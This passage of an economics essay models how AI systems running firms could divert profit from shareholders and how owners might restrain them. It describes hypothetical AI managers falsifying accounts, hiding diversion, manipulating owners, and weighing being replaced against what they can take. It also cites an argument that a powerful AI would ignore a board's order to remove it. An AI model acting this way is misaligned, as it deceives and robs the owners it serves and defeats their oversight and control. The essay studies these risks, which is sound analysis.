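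**False accounts** do not move value themselves, but they hide that it is missing. An AI that keeps a firm's books could invent a bank balance as easily as Parmalat's managers did. An auditor who asked the bank directly would still discover the fraud. But if the auditor relied on the same AI model, that model might repeat the bookkeeper's mistakes without any plan to help it, as Claudius's chief executive did.

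An AI could not profit from selling a controlling block, because it has none. Researchers who estimate private benefits from the prices of blocks or votes would therefore tend to miss whatever the AI was getting. They might still notice that investors paid less for firms that AI systems ran.

### Two firms run by the same model

Several of these channels mainly require a friendly counterparty, so it matters whether one would show up in the company's accounts. IAS 24, the international accounting standard on related parties, requires companies to disclose their transactions with related parties but does not require those transactions to be at fair prices. Related parties include anyone who controls the company, has significant influence over it or belongs to its key management, along with their close relatives and the companies these people control.

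Suppose the same model runs a dairy company and a company that makes its cartons. IAS 24 treats managers as persons, so the model probably does not count as a manager. Even if it did, two companies are not related under the standard merely because they share a director or another key manager. If the model's developer supplied management services to the dairy, the developer would be a related party of the dairy, which would have to disclose the developer's fees but not what it paid for cartons.

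An auditor could still argue that the two companies are related. Under the standard, companies must consider the substance of a relationship and not only its legal form, and two companies are related if a person who controls one is a key manager of the other. But the auditor would have to accept that an AI without shares can control a company.

Two copies of a model might not favor each other anyway. In Project Deal, the agent selling the ping-pong balls expressed pleasure that they were going to "a fellow Claude", but the buyer had proposed the $3 price, so the exchange is not evidence of a discount. Copies instructed to maximize different firms' profits might bargain as hard as strangers. Investors would need to see the prices to know, and under the standard as written they probably would not see them.

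### Penalties for an agent with nothing to seize

A human controller holds back mostly because he has something to lose, such as the value of his own shares, his other wealth or his freedom. An AI without property has none of these. In the example based on Shleifer and Wolfenzon's model, rising fines kept a founder with a 50 percent chance of getting caught from diverting more than 35 percent of revenue. Suppose an AI with no shares faces the same odds, and the authorities can recover the money if they catch it but cannot collect a fine. Each extra unit it diverts brings it half a unit on average, with no penalty to offset the gain, so it diverts everything, and it would do so even with a 99 percent chance of getting caught.

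If a court fined the firm, the shareholders would pay for a diversion that had already cost them money. Fining the AI's developer or operator makes more sense, since either can change the model. But limited liability, which let thrift owners leave their losses to an insurer, would limit how much a court could collect from a small operator.

The owners can also replace the AI, which is a penalty only if the AI values staying in charge. Suppose it could divert 100, with a 50 percent chance that the owners notice, recover the money and replace it. If staying in charge is worth 150 to it, the expected gain is 50 and the expected loss is 75, so it leaves the money alone. If the owners already plan to install a newer model next year, staying until then may be worth only 20 to it. The expected loss is then 10, so it takes the money. Frequent upgrades, which owners would want for other reasons, therefore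 weaken this penalty.

### How much an AI would take

The basic model of diversion assumes that the controller values a diverted unit of profit as much as a unit of dividends. This is reasonable for a person who takes money, but an AI might have little use for it. One extra number, b, can represent how much a diverted unit is worth to the controller. La Porta and colleagues did not include this extension in their model, and it rests on no data. With a as the controller's share of the firm, s as the fraction of profit diverted and k as the difficulty of diversion, the controller receives

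a(1 − s) + bs − ½ks²

Each extra unit diverted brings b and costs a in lost dividends plus ks in concealment and risk. The controller therefore stops at

s = (b − a) / k, up to a maximum of 1, or zero if b is no more than a

| Controller | a | b | Diverts at k = 2 | Diverts at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family that takes money | 0.3 | 1 | 35% | 7% |
| AI with no shares and strong aims of its own | 0 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
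| AI with no shares and weak aims of its own | 0 | 0.2 | 10% | 2% |
| AI with 20% of the shares and strong aims of its own | 0.2 | 1 | 40% | 8% |
| AI that values only its owners' return | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AI with strong aims takes more than the family because it bears none of the loss. The human owners could give it shares, but at k = 2 this would leave them with less. With no shares, the AI diverts half the profit and leaves them the other half. With a 20 percent stake, it leaves 60 percent of the profit, but the human owners receive only 80 percent of that, or 48 percent of the total. Giving the AI free shares benefits the human owners only if k is below 2. At k = 1, an AI with no shares would take everything, while one with half the shares would leave the human owners a quarter of the profit.

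The result depends much more on b than on the AI's shareholding, and owners cannot observe b. A positive b need not reflect greed. Claudius gave discounts as if it valued pleasing customers, which works like a small positive b. A developer can change an AI's b through training, whereas shareholders can do little about a human controller's desires.

A common model would also make b the same at every firm it runs. An investor with shares in 100 family firms can expect some families to take a lot and others almost nothing. If one model runs all 100 firms, diversifying does not protect the investor from the risk that the model aims to take a lot.

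The difficulty of diversion, k, could be higher or lower for an AI than for a person. An AI might know the law better than its auditors and forge documents more convincingly, which would lower k. But Andon Labs says it monitors every interaction its agents have, and Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi on AXRP, pointed out that people can examine an AI's internal workings more easily than a human brain. The threat of prison raises k for a human controller but not for an AI, so monitoring would have to raise k enough to compensate.

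### Would AI systems respect shareholders' property?

Assadi thinks that AI systems with property of their own would leave human property alone. He argues that the other 49 American states do not amend the constitution and divide up Alaska's property, which he values at about a trillion dollars, because each state would fear being next and people would have less reason to work or invest. Filan objected that human shareholders who do no work would be in a weaker position than Alaskans, because AI systems could agree to take only from those who produce nothing. Assadi replied that each AI would expect newer models to make it obsolete and leave it living off its savings too, so it would not want a rule that allowed others to seize them.

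This argument is against total confiscation, but tunneling takes only part of the co-owners' property. When Filan asked about partial taking, Assadi accepted that it can be economically rational. His example was Thomas Jefferson's plan for American Indian land. As he understands it, the government would have pressed tribes to give up most of their land in return for plows and training in farming, and would then have respected their right to the rest. Assadi did not claim the plan was just. He thought humans were much more likely to lose part of their property in a war with AI systems if those systems owned no property.

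The earlier cases suggest that having a stake in the property system does not prevent tunneling. The Peronnet family and the Mexican bankers relied on property rights as much as anyone, and still took value from other people. Hundreds of Bulgarian firms left the stock exchange on terms bad for minority shareholders, yet property rights in general survived. AI systems could likewise protect everyone's legal title to shares while diverting part of the profit those shares were supposed to bring.

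The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the first post of a series called *Classical Liberal AGI*, bases his argument more on trade than on fear. Humans start out with the computing power, capital and physical labor that AI systems will need, so AI-run firms that stay within human law should grow faster than those that don't. Similarly, Khodorkovsky treated other shareholders better once he wanted investors to trust Yukos shares. This restraint would weaken as AI-run firms became able to pay for their growth from their own profits.

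Patel then compares human owners to retired people. Americans with six-figure incomes give up roughly 20 percent of their income to support the elderly because obeying the law is easier than the alternatives, though they might rebel at 99 percent. AI systems might tolerate moderate payments to shareholders for the same reason. But an AI that runs a firm, unlike most employees, controls the records that show what it owes, so it could pay less without openly refusing.

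In a blog post, Beren Millidge expects AI managers to gain at owners' expense even without theft. Managers know far more about a company than its investors do, and he thinks the gap would be wider with AI managers that are faster and smarter than the people overseeing them. He also argues that small gains to the AI systems would compound, because they could reinvest whatever they kept.

Suppose AI-run firms earn 20 percent a year on their capital and reinvest all of it, and the AI systems keep 10 percent of the profit for themselves. The owners' capital grows by 18 percent a year, and the total grows by 20 percent. After 50 years the owners hold 43 percent of the total. If firms earned only 5 percent a year, the owners would still hold 79 percent. Faster growth erodes their share sooner, as Millidge predicts. In the first case the owners would also be nearly 4,000 times richer than at the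 start, which fits his view that people could live very well while losing control of the economy.

This compounding requires AI systems to accumulate capital, either as legal owners or through firms whose owners have stopped paying attention. An AI that spent the diverted money on its own projects would cost the owners the same 10 percent a year, but it would not build up a rival fortune.

Lermen (2026), in *On Owning Galaxies*, thinks such calculations miss the point because property rights depend on power. Even if a board could prove its right to remove a much more powerful AI, the AI would have no reason to obey. Lermen also doubts that a group of AI systems would extend their own property rules to humans. In the model, this corresponds to a k close to zero, and an AI with any aims of its own would take everything.

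He adds that an AI that respected the law could still persuade people to sign their property away. That would defeat the protection Bulgaria adopted in 2002, when it required a majority of minority shareholders to approve a buyout price, because their approval protects them only if they can judge the offer. A commenter on Lermen's post replied that developers may succeed in training AI systems to follow published instructions, including instructions to defer to a corporate board, and that money and ownership could then survive. Lermen answered that training a model to follow a document written for chatbots was unlikely to work for a much more capable system.

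### How owners could keep some control

If the outcome lies between Lermen's and Patel's expectations, it depends partly on what kind of ownership people have. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare proposals for sharing the income from a fully automated economy according to how much control each gives to citizens. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that can do all human work.)

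| Proposal | What citizens control | How it would restrain a diverting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Votes for the politicians who tax and regulate firms | Only through taxes and laws |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A state fund that owns shares | One large shareholder can act for everyone |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, possibly with votes | Shareholders can act, if enough of them vote |
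| Basic capital with kill switches | Devices that can shut down machines | Owners can stop production themselves |

The last column is an inference from the earlier cases, since Trammell and Ho do not discuss tunneling. Giving everyone shares could recreate the problem that small shareholders have little reason to study a firm or vote. Non-voting shares would leave them with no way to remove the AI. Trammell and Ho mention arrangements in which minority shareholders could veto certain changes in company policy, which would help prevent cheap share issues but not wasteful day-to-day spending.

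A sovereign wealth fund avoids the coordination problem. Gazprom recovered assets after the Russian state, its largest shareholder, replaced the chief executive. But the state also used Gazprom to buy media that had criticized the government, so a fund that removes a self-serving AI may let politicians use the firm for their own aims.

Trammell and Ho compare the kill switch to a strike, in which workers withdraw their labor until they get better terms. The switch would work even against an AI that owned nothing, provided that the AI wanted the machines to keep running. But if a factory earns 100 a year and its AI manager diverts 40, shutting it down for a year costs the owners the 60 they would otherwise receive. They would gain only if the shutdown made the AI take less in later years. If it ended all diversion, they would recover the 60 in a year and a half. They would first have to detect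 the diversion, which the AI could hide because it keeps the accounts.
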